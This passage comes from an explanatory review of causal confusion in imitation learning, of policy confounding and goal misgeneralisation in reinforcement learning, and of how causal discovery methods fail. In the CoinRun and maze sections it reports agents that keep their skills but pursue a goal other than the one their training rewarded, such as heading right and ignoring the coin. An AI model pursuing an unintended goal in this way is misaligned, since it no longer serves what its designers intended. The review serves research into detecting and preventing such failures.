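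The gaze-based approach assumes that people look at what they act on and ignore the rest, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts get distracted too. Gaze also shows only where in the image the relevant information is, so it cannot stop a network from inferring the last action from a sequence of frames and copying it. The researchers say their method is not designed to prevent this.

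*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets people explain their actions more directly. Before teaching a robot arm, a person sticks small markers on the relevant objects, and while demonstrating says things like "pick up the cup". Suppose a bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of the cup. Then "go to the cup" and "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl" produce the same actions in every demonstration, as does any weighted average of the two. More demonstrations of the same kind can't show which rule the person is following, but a marker on the cup can.

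The training has two phases. In the first, the software blacks out everything in the image except the marked or mentioned objects. From what is left, the network learns to imitate the person and to output the positions of the markers. In the second phase, another network learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot can later work without markers or instructions.

In a simulated task, the robot learned to pick up a block from the left or right of a table and was then tested with the block in the middle. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded in this test, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. Ten people then taught a real arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes on each method. In that time they gave about 11 plain demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. Robots trained on the pooled data succeeded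 in over 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with plain cloning.

The extra information clearly helped more than two additional demonstrations. It is harder to tell whether it worked by preventing causal confusion. The cup always started in the same place, yet the robot trained by behavior cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. Clutter may have misled it, but it may also have had too few demonstrations to learn a precise grasp from full images. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, so complete beginners might find it harder to know what to mark.

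### An expert who knew more than the learner

All these remedies help the learner ignore information, but they do not help if the expert acted on something the learner cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The expert has been told where it is and always opens the right one. The learner sees a long record of the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert was told.

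The learner correctly concludes that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. When its own turn comes, it imitates the expert by picking a box at random, say box 1. It then consults its model about what will happen next. In the record, whenever someone opened box 1, the prize was in box 1, so

P(prize | box 1) = 1.

The learner is now certain that it will find the prize, though it has only an even chance. Its model predicts the expert perfectly, but the learner mistakenly treats its own random choice as if the expert had made it, and therefore as evidence about where the prize is.

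The location θ of the prize is a confounder here, because it affects both the expert's choice and the result. If the learner counts its choice as an intervention, it deletes the factor that describes how the expert chooses, as in the truncated factorisation. Choosing a box then says nothing about θ, and

P(prize | do(box 1)) = P(θ = 1) × 1 + P(θ = 2) × 0 = 1/2.

The error can also stop the learner from correcting itself. Suppose the expert picks the better box only 90% of the time, and the better box pays out on 70% of tries and the other on 30%. The learner picks box 1 at random and gets nothing. Counting only the result, the probability that box 1 is better falls from 50% to 30%. But if the learner also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to

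(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%.

Each time the agent picks box 1 again, the choice multiplies its odds in favour of that box by 9, and the failure then multiplies them by 3/7. The agent therefore becomes more confident in box 1 with each failed attempt.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar game with several slot machines, running each kind of learner three times for 20 rounds. One learner that treated its own actions as evidence played the same wrong machine in 19 rounds, although it won only five times. Another also mostly played a wrong machine, and the third happened to settle on the best one. All three learners that treated their actions as interventions explored more at first and were playing the best machine by the end. Three runs are only an illustration, but in theory too, a learner that treats its actions as interventions comes to act like the expert under broad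 conditions.

To make this correction, the learner needs to know the causal structure. If somebody put the prize into whichever box the player had chosen, the record would look the same, but the choice would determine where the prize is, and the learner would be right to expect the prize in the box it chooses. If the learner can see θ, or if its observations reveal it, the two calculations agree and no correction is needed. Training can also teach a network to treat its actions as interventions, but only if the error signal is counterfactual, meaning that it is based on what the expert would have done in the learner's place. The original recordings do not contain this information.

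The same mistake can affect any model that generates a sequence one step at a time and reads back its own output, including a language model. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. Later work listed by MATS, an AI safety research programme, describes a related problem. When a model generates a series of actions, its implicit prediction of what kind of policy is producing them can act as a confounder.

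### Earlier history as an instrument

Hidden knowledge makes it harder to decide what to do with the past. A learner that cannot see what the expert saw needs its history to infer it, but the same history allows it to copy old actions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, try to keep the useful part of history and discard the misleading part. Their example is airline pricing. The experts know about seasonal demand, which the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs, which neither the experts nor the learner know when the experts set their margins, also affect the recorded prices. The recorded action is

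aₜ = (expert's intended action, given the state and the hidden knowledge) + noise uₜ,

and the noise also affects the states. Predicting aₜ from the full history therefore teaches the learner to imitate the noise along with the expert.

The solution is an instrumental variable, which affects the input, is unrelated to the noise, and affects the action only through the input. Suppose a drone's position is s = z + u, where z depends on where the drone was earlier and u is a gust of wind. The pilot's intended action equals s, but the wind also adds u to the recorded action, so a = s + u. If z and u are independent and each has variance 1, regressing a on s gives a slope of 1.5 instead of the correct 1. The instrument z is unrelated to the wind, so using only the variation in s that comes from z gives the correct slope, cov(a, z)/cov(s, z) = 1.

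Shao and colleagues use the history up to k steps ago as the instrument, assuming that the noise k steps ago is unrelated to the noise now. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate plausible recent histories from the earlier history. It then fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from these generated histories, which do not contain the actual recent noise. They prove that the reward lost relative to the expert is at most

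T² (c ε ν + 2δ),

where T is the number of time steps, ε is the training error, c measures how strongly the noise disturbs behaviour, ν is larger for weaker instruments, and δ is the part of the expert's hidden knowledge that history does not reveal. Waiting longer for the noise to fade makes the instrument weaker, so ν grows with k.

The comparison used a simulated pricing task and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. The robots had to match a changing target speed that only the expert could see. DML-IL came closest to the expert in all four tasks. Cloning did little better than acting at random in the pricing task, and giving it the full history barely helped. A method that handled the noise but ignored the expert's hidden knowledge fell between cloning and DML-IL. When k reached 20 in the pricing task, DML-IL did about as well as that method, because events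 20 steps ago are weak predictors of current demand.

In these experiments, the researchers added the noise themselves, in a form that fits the method. Real noise may not simply add to the action, and Shao and colleagues expect this to rule out many uses in healthcare. The user must also supply k or an upper bound on it, and generally cannot confirm from the demonstrations that the choice is right. If k is too small, the instrument still carries some of the noise, and the learner keeps imitating it.

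## Reinforcement learning: correlations made by the agent's habits and its training levels

An agent that learns by reinforcement has no expert whose hidden knowledge could mislead it, but its data can still contain spurious correlations. The agent acts in the environment itself and observes what follows, which Bareinboim and colleagues call online learning, so its data record the effects of its own interventions. However, it sets only its actions. What it observes, such as where it is or what it is carrying, depends partly on what it did earlier. Once it always acts the same way, it keeps seeing the same combinations of observations, some of which correlate only because of its habits. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

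### The Frozen T-Maze

In the main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must then walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal, -1 for reaching the wrong one, and -0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location, but it sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

While the agent moves at random, its location carries no information about the signal, so it needs both to predict its reward. After training, it takes the upper path when the signal is green and the lower path when it is purple. Its location now reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and follow whichever path it is on. Suau and colleagues then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that makes the agent slip from one path to the other. After slipping, an agent that relies on its location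 heads for the wrong goal.

The relevant path in the causal graph is

location now ← first move ← signal → goal that pays.

The signal confounds the agent's location and the rewarded goal. Unlike the learner in the two-box example, the agent sees the confounder, but it learns to ignore it. If the first move were random, there would be no arrow from the signal to that move, and no correlation between location and goal.

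Training does little to discourage the habit. Suppose the agent strays onto the other path in a fraction ε of episodes. In those episodes, ignoring the signal changes the reward from 1 to −1, which lowers the average reward per episode by 2ε. At ε = 5%, that is 0.1, the same as the penalty for a single step. If the agent never strays, ignoring the signal does not lower its reward.

### Valid everywhere, or only on the usual path

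Suau and colleagues define a state representation Φ as a function that keeps some of the observed variables, which may include past ones, and drops the rest. They distinguish two kinds:

- A representation is Markov if the variables it keeps predict the reward and the next represented state as well as the full set does, for every state and action.
- It is π-Markov if this holds for the states that the policy π visits and the actions π takes there.

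In the maze, the initial signal and the current location together form a Markov representation, which would no longer be Markov if either were removed. Under the optimal policy, location alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards. Suau and colleagues prove that for any policy and any minimal Markov representation, there is a π-Markov representation that uses only variables from the Markov one, and sometimes not all of them. In the extreme case of an agent that never moves, the π-Markov representation needs no variables.

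They also prove that whenever fewer variables are enough, the policy confounds the representation. This means that for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or that the corresponding inequality holds for the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. On the right, do(Φ(s)) allows every state that matches the kept variables, visited or not. At the green goal, the left side is 1, while the right side can be 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

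A policy can also make an irrelevant variable look useful. If an agent always starts in the same place and follows the same route, it can infer its position from a clock and choose its actions by the clock alone. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents relied on a game's timer or on clouds in the background.

### Experiments and partial remedies

Suau and colleagues ran experiments in three small grid worlds, with ten training runs per method. Besides the maze, they used Key2Door and Diversion. In Key2Door, the agent picks up a key near the start of a corridor and carries it to a door at the other end, but in the test it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, a sign in the test forces the agent off its usual row. The agent always sees its full position in Diversion, which shows that policy confounding does not require hidden information.

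Two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, gave different results. PPO learns only from the experience of its current policy. In all three games, its score in the test version rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN learns from a stored buffer of past experience, which includes the behaviour of older policies, and it played optimally in both versions.

To check why the scores fell, they gave PPO's network the same history twice, switching only the signal, and measured how much its choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's choice at the top right of the maze, late in its route. By 100,000 steps, the signal influenced its choice only at the start. This change is better evidence for policy confounding than the falling scores, which could have other causes.

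The remedies they tried all widen the range of situations in the training data:

- **A large buffer.** DQN did well with room for 100,000 experiences, but with only 10,000 its test score fell, because the buffer soon contained little except the latest routes.
- **Continued exploration.** In the maze, DQN did well even with the small buffer if it kept taking 10% of its actions at random.
- **Noise.** PPO's test score in the maze no longer fell when random actions replaced 20% of its choices.

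Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. A few random steps can move an agent from one row to another, but they rarely take it to the door without the key. Adding more randomness can change which policy is best and may be dangerous in safety-critical settings.

Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic environments. The best evidence from larger environments comes from *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), in which Lan, Zhang and Hsieh trained 160 agents to control simulated walking robots. They then had each agent take over midway through another agent's successful run, with the robot and the physics unchanged. PPO agents controlling a humanoid normally failed 3.9% of the time, but they failed in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO agents. PPO agents controlling a four-legged robot, which is harder to topple, failed in only 3.5%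 of such takeovers.

Suau and colleagues interpret this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which agents rely on features of their own habitual postures. But the agents' postures hardly overlapped, so an agent may never have learned to recover from an unfamiliar one, and this explanation doesn't require a false cue. Lan and colleagues also trained agents that sometimes started from points in their own earlier runs. This cut the failure rate of another algorithm, SAC, by more than a factor of three in most settings. Both explanations are consistent with that result.

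### The advantage function

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make each action they tried more or less likely, in proportion to a weight. The simplest weight is the action's value Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Most implementations instead use the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the average value of the state under the current policy. The usual reason for subtracting V is that it makes the updates less noisy. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that it also counteracts policy confounding.

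If a network's representation Φ treats several states as the same, V becomes an average over all of them, weighted by how often the policy visits each. Suau proves that the advantage is then

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this state and action among all those that look the same to the network, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. If one combination makes up nearly all of the agent's experience, its weight is close to zero.

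The table shows this for a network that uses only location, at the cell next to the door in Key2Door. Moving right from that cell has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy.

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key at this cell | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
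| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as weights, every visit with the key has its full effect in making moving right more likely, and visits without the key do nothing to reduce that likelihood. With advantages, the common visits with the key have less effect as the habit forms, while the rare visit without the key makes moving right much less likely.

Subtracting V does not change the average update, so with unlimited data per update, both weights would have the same effect. They differ in practice because real updates use small batches, which may contain no visits without the key. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the maze.

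Suau compared the two weights in the same three games, using PPO and a simpler method called REINFORCE. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. PPO had failed in the earlier experiments even though it normally uses advantages. Suau's explanation is that most implementations of PPO also normalise the advantages in each batch, which removes the scaling effect. When he switched normalisation on in Key2Door, the agents again failed in the test version.

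The benefit may not come only from the weights. In the maze, agents trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes, while those trained on Q-values settled on one route per signal. When routes for different signals overlap, an agent can't use its location in place of the signal, so the varied experience would also have discouraged the habit. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments. The proof also assumes that Q is estimated from the full state, which isn't true if the network estimating it has the same blind spot.

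### CoinRun and correlations built into the levels

Correlations produced by policy confounding break when the agent takes a different path through the same environment. Other correlations hold on every path the agent could take and break only in a different environment. In Pong, the correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle is mostly of this second type, because it comes from how the opponent is programmed.

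The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left, has to avoid obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then placed the coin at random (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

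More exploration would not have helped, because the coin was at the right-hand end whatever the agent did. Training on more levels would have helped only if the coin's position varied between them.

To find out what the agents were pursuing instead of the coin, Langosco and colleagues let them pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

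An agent that runs past a coin often picks it up by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They then used a proprietary algorithm to generate two candidate goals from unlabelled images of the new levels, and a person picked the right one. After further training on that goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins.

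### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins elsewhere.

The problem was harder to fix in other games, which needed more variation in the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner. Agents still relied on location unless the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

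In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two of their three maze games and about 1% in the third.

They also prove that training can fail when only a small share of levels distinguishes the two goals. If total reward lies between 0 and 1 and that share is α, an agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses at most α on average. Training that only gets within α of the best possible score may therefore stop at the wrong goal. Rare detours in the Frozen T-Maze pose the same problem. As a remedy, they propose training against the worst case instead of the average.

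If the training levels fit more than one goal, the agent's choice depends on what its network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally mattered more than colour in 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes. The difference suggests that the preference depends on the objects and networks used.

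Brown and Young also trained most of these agents on two goals, one after the other. The agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second, even if the two goals had nothing in common. When the goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. An agent's goal can therefore depend on levels it no longer trains on. But the order of the two stages explained only a small part of the differences between agents, and the study used only one type of network.

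A readable policy can reveal such a problem before the agent enters a new environment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, trained with the goal always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve only this layout, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck has also lost some of its ability, whereas the CoinRun agents still played well.

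### When habits and levels combine

Some correlations come from the training levels and the agent's policy together. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four training levels, each with its own background colour. The agent starts at the end of a different arm of a cross in each level and has to reach the centre. If it always goes straight there, it sees each colour with only one action and can learn to act on colour alone. If it also visits the ends of the other arms in every level, it sees each colour with all four positions, and colour no longer predicts the right action.

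This exploration doesn't help the agent score well in the training levels, where it already knows the shortest way, but it does help in a new level with a white background, which the agent could never have reached during training. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore begin each training episode with a phase of pure exploration, after which the agent starts the actual task from wherever it ended up. This improved performance in unseen levels on several benchmarks, including a 3D game.

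Visiting more states is not enough if the agent learns the wrong values for them. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to DQN's buffer in a game with four connected rooms, performance in new levels improved slightly, but the average error in the agent's value estimates grew. They note that wrong values can create new spurious correlations, because they link observations to rewards the agent would not get. With the exploration phase, the agent practised the task from the new states, which kept its value estimates more accurate and improved performance more.

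## Learning a causal graph from data, and how it comes out wrong

None of the agents that failed in the mazes or in CoinRun had an explicit causal graph. Planning with a correct graph would have prevented some of those failures, but in most environments nobody can write the graph down, so a program has to estimate it, a task called causal discovery. Every method depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm. When an assumption fails, the program still returns a graph, often with no sign of which arrows are wrong.

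### Four kinds of method

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses tests of independence:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test each linked pair for independence, first without conditions, then given one neighbouring variable, then two, and so on. If a test finds the pair independent, delete the link and record the variables that made them so.
3. Look for cases where X and Y are both linked to Z but not to each other. If Z is not among the variables recorded for X and Y, draw X → Z ← Y. A variable with two arrows pointing into it, like Z, is a collider.
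4. Orient any remaining link for which one direction would create a cycle or a new collider.
5. Leave the other links without a direction.

Step 3 works because two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known, as with the two coins in the first section. If Z were a link in a chain or a common cause, X and Y would be dependent until Z was known.

Score-based methods rate whole graphs. A typical score is the log-likelihood of the data minus ½ log N for each parameter, where N is the number of records. Greedy equivalence search (GES) changes the graph step by step as long as the score improves.

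A third group of methods restricts the form of the equations. DirectLiNGAM assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. If X causes Y, the residual from regressing Y on X is independent of X. The residual from regressing X on Y is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it, and this difference reveals the direction. With Gaussian noise, the residual is independent of the predictor in both regressions, so the direction can't be determined this way.

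The fourth approach is continuous optimisation, also called differentiable causal discovery. NOTEARS, from 2018, puts the strengths of all possible arrows between d variables into a matrix W and solves

minimise prediction error(W) + λ Σ|Wᵢⱼ|, subject to tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0.

W ∘ W squares each entry of W. The left side of the constraint adds up the weights of all closed paths, so it is zero only if the graph has no cycles. The program can then search by gradient descent instead of trying graphs one by one.

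### Several graphs for the same data

Even a perfect test of independence leaves the direction of some links undetermined. Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same independences. This happens exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. A chain, its reversal and a common cause in the middle form one equivalence class, which is why no amount of passive data could distinguish them in the first section.

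Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026), in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, apply this to a method that assigns a probability to every graph. If the truth is X₁ → X₂ → X₃, the three equivalent graphs each end up with a probability of 1/3. The true arrow X₁ → X₂ appears in only one of them, so it gets a probability of 1/3, while X₂ → X₃ appears in two and gets 2/3.

How many link directions an equivalence class leaves undetermined depends on the graph. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compared DirectLiNGAM with FLOP, a score-based method that finds only the equivalence class, using 50 variables, 1,000 records and noise that met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. On random graphs, the equivalence classes were small and FLOP made fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM. On chains without colliders, 50 graphs fit equally well, one for each variable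 that could be the starting point. FLOP still found the links but had to guess their directions, and DirectLiNGAM did better.

An agent can handle this kind of uncertainty if the program reports it. When a link has no direction, the agent knows that the direction is unresolved, and an experiment on one of the two variables can settle it.

### Hidden common causes

PC, GES and NOTEARS all assume causal sufficiency, so their graphs cannot represent a hidden common cause. In the game where a hidden C drives both X and Y, no recorded variable makes X and Y independent, so PC keeps the link between them. Suppose the log also contains A, which affects only Y. A and X are independent, and both are linked to Y, so PC draws X → Y ← A. An agent that trusts the false arrow from X will pay to set X, expecting Y = 1 with probability 0.82 when the true probability is 0.5.

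More data makes this error more likely. Ghosh and colleagues calculate how strong the correlation from a hidden cause must be before a common Bayesian score is higher with the false arrow than without it. For linear Gaussian data, the threshold is about

√(log N / N),

which is 0.21 for 100 records, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 5,000. The arrow tends to point to whichever of the two variables has recorded causes that explain more of its variation.

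They then tested how a hidden common cause affects the rest of the graph. They used networks of five variables, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible graph exactly. For each of four structural cases, they drew 20 combinations of a graph and an unlinked pair of variables. For each combination, they generated ten datasets of 5,000 records, with and without a hidden common cause of the pair. The table gives the average probability that the method assigned to the true arrows and to the false one.

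| Colliders near the pair | True arrows, without and with the hidden cause | False arrow, without and with the hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| Some, and the false arrow keeps or adds to them | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.02, 0.83 |
| Some, and the false arrow destroys at least one | 0.85, 0.62 | 0.08, 0.61 |
| None, and the false arrow creates one | 0.54, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.89 |
| None, and the false arrow creates none | 0.57, 0.59 | 0.03, 0.69 |

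Ghosh and colleagues call the first and third rows silent failures. In both, the method gives the false arrow about as high a probability as the true ones, so someone who checks only the arrows with low probabilities would miss the error. In the third row, which includes the example with A, the hidden cause even raises the probabilities of the true arrows. In the other two rows, the surrounding arrows get low probabilities, which at least warns the user. The analysis covers one hidden cause of exactly two variables, but real systems may have many hidden causes that overlap.

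Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. In its graphs, a double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause, and a circle at the end of a link means that the data don't determine whether that end has an arrowhead. From the log with A, FCI can infer that Y does not cause X, but not whether X causes Y or something hidden causes both. If the log also contains B, which affects only X, then B and Y are independent. If X affected Y, B would influence Y through X, and the two would be dependent. FCI can therefore draw X ↔ Y, and the agent can conclude that it should not pay.

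This caution requires many tests. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, note that a single false finding of independence is enough to delete a link. If each test has a 5% chance of missing a real dependence, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will miss it. They therefore start from a score-based graph and run only the tests needed to block particular paths. They also tried a deliberately crude method, LV-Dumb, which runs no such tests and can never draw a double-headed arrow. In simulations it was often as accurate as their careful method. Since an agent may need a double-headed arrow, this result is better evidence of the limits of average accuracy as a measure than it is evidence about hidden causes.

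### Effects that cancel

PC also depends on faithfulness, which fails when effects cancel. Suppose that

- Z = 2X + noise
- Y = 3Z − 6X + noise

where X and both noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1. X raises Y by 2 × 3 = 6 through Z and lowers it by 6 directly. The two effects cancel, so X and Y are independent.

PC deletes the link between X and Y in its first round of tests, which condition on nothing, and keeps the links from Z to X and Y. Because X and Y were independent without conditioning on Z, PC draws X → Z ← Y. This reverses the true arrow from Z to Y. Each unit of Z adds 3 to Y, but an agent that trusts the graph predicts that setting Z has no effect on Y. If the agent gains one point per unit of Y and loses one point per unit of Z, it misses a net gain of 2 points for each unit of Z it could have added.

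More data will not correct this. A model in which Y has variance 10 and no causes, and Z = 2X + 0.3Y + noise of variance 0.1, produces exactly the same distribution. (If the noise were not Gaussian, DirectLiNGAM could still recover the true graph, because it finds the order of the variables before it decides which arrows to keep.)

Many systems are built to cancel disturbances, so the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the effects are random, does not apply to them. A good thermostat runs the heating just enough to offset the cold outside, so the indoor temperature is unrelated to the outdoor temperature, even though it would change with the weather if the heating were fixed. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, give the example of a gene that affects another gene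 both directly and through a third gene that compensates. An agent trained to keep some quantity steady would itself generate data of this kind.

The choice of test can create further cancellations. Many programs test for correlation, but variables can be dependent without being correlated. Kugler and colleagues construct a linear system with non-Gaussian noise in which this happens, and a correlation test would delete a true link that a full test of independence would keep. In a second system, the full test fails and the correlations give the right answer. The two tests rely on different assumptions, neither of which implies the other or can be confirmed from the data.

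### Near-cancellation and small samples

Effects that nearly cancel can also produce a wrong graph. If the direct effect of X on Y is −5.9 instead of −6, the correlation between them is 0.03. With 1,000 records, a test at the 5% level misses this correlation about 83% of the time, and PC draws the same wrong graph as before. With 100,000 records, the test would almost certainly detect it, but PC would then link all three variables and return no directions, because all six ways of ordering them fit the data.

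Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, asked how common near-cancellation is. They draw the strength of each arrow uniformly from −1 to 1 and require every correlation that should exist, including correlations given other variables, to exceed a threshold λ. In a graph of three fully linked variables, one of these conditions is that

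a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃

should not be close to zero, where aᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j. Whatever the indirect effect a₁₂a₂₃ is, the direct effect has about a 5% chance of bringing the sum within 0.05 of zero. That is a modest risk, but the number of conditions grows quickly. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible sets of other variables to condition on, which makes up to 11,520 correlations.

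Uhler and colleagues prove bounds on the share of graphs that violate at least one condition. They find that this share can be surprisingly large even for ten variables with an average of two neighbours each and λ = 0.01. A correlation of 0.01 is only one standard error at 10,000 records, so a sample of that size would not reliably reveal it. Their result concerns PC and similar methods, and they leave open how far it extends to score-based methods. According to *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019), in the worst case the number of variables may have to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of records.

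### Direction from the units of measurement

NOTEARS does not test for independence, so cancellation affects it less. But its usual measure of error, least squares, depends on the units of the data. Suppose X and Y are both in centimetres, X has variance 1, and Y = 2X + noise of variance 1, so Y has variance 5. For the graph X → Y, the total unexplained variance is 1 for X plus 1 for Y, or 2. For Y → X, it is 5 for Y plus 0.2 for X, or 5.2. Least squares therefore gives the correct direction.

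If somebody records Y in decimetres, its variance falls to 0.05. The totals become 1.01 for X → Y and 0.25 for Y → X, so the same method reverses the arrow. If both variables are standardised to variance 1, both totals are 1.2.

In simulated data, variance tends to grow from causes to effects, because each variable adds its own noise to what comes from its causes. This usually makes the correct direction easier to find. Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that methods like NOTEARS lose much of their accuracy once the data are standardised. They also proposed a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and then uses regression to choose each variable's causes from those before it.

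*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 methods under eight broken assumptions, in more than 70,000 runs. The table shows some of the results for ten variables, 2,000 records and linear effects, averaged over ten datasets. The first number in each cell is the structural Hamming distance, the number of links one must add, delete or reverse to correct the graph. The second is the structural intervention distance, the number of ordered pairs of variables, out of 90, for which the graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention.

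| Data | PC | NOTEARS | Sorting by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 12.4 / 40.9 | 1.5 / 1.8 | 11.2 / 8.4 |
| Hidden common causes | 18.1 / 58.1 | 8.5 / 9.5 | 17.6 / 12.6 |
| Measurement error | 19.4 / 48.0 | 12.5 / 19.6 | 19.6 / 11.4 |
| Cancelling effects | 13.9 / 40.6 | 2.7 / 3.1 | 12.4 / 13.5 |
| Non-linear effects | 17.1 / 64.9 | 19.0 / 58.3 | 15.6 / 39.0 |
| Standardised variables | 12.4 / 40.9 | 18.0 / 60.5 | 30.7 / 54.5 |

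Standardising the data did not change PC's results but raised NOTEARS's errors from 1.5 to 18.0. Sorting by variance then made more errors than random graphs, which averaged 26.7. Yi and colleagues conclude that differentiable methods are robust to most violations of assumptions other than a change of scale. But the other tests kept the original units, so much of the apparent robustness to hidden causes may also come from the variances. In the test with hidden causes, sorting by variance got far more interventions right than PC, even though it has no way to account for hidden causes.

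The researchers also chose the settings that worked best for each method on each dataset, which is impossible when the true graph is unknown. Cancellation barely affected PC, perhaps because cancellation can occur only where an arrow runs alongside an indirect path, and PC was already making many errors elsewhere. Yi and colleagues mention that a different error measure can make linear differentiable methods independent of scale. This removes the artefact, along with any accuracy the methods gained from it.

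### Selection, feedback and changing mechanisms

A program given only selected records may link unrelated variables. For example, PC would link skill and luck in a log of only successful episodes. FCI can give such a link its own mark, an undirected line, but only if the other recorded variables rule out the alternatives.

When mechanisms differ between domains, a learned graph can gain false links or lose true ones. Suppose X and Y are independent with variance 1 within each of two domains, but both have mean 0 in one domain and mean 2 in the other. If the two domains are pooled equally, X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, because the domain acts as a hidden common cause. If instead each unit of X raises Y by 1 in one half of the data and lowers it by 1 in the other, the correlation is zero, and a learner that uses a correlation test will delete the true link.

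Feedback breaks the assumption that the graph has no cycles. The heating affects the room's temperature, and the temperature affects the heating through the thermostat. If the records are frequent enough, a graph over time steps can represent this without a cycle, and every arrow between time steps must point forward. With one record a day, both effects occur within the period that a single record covers, and any graph without cycles must omit one of them.

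*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of methods for such time series. It applied ten methods to 33 kinds of violation, each at five levels of severity, in about 30 million runs. The violations include hidden causes, near-cancellation, missing data, sensor failures and mechanisms that change partway through. It left out feedback within a time step because there may then be no single true graph to compare results with. Whether a system has cycles can depend on how often it is sampled.

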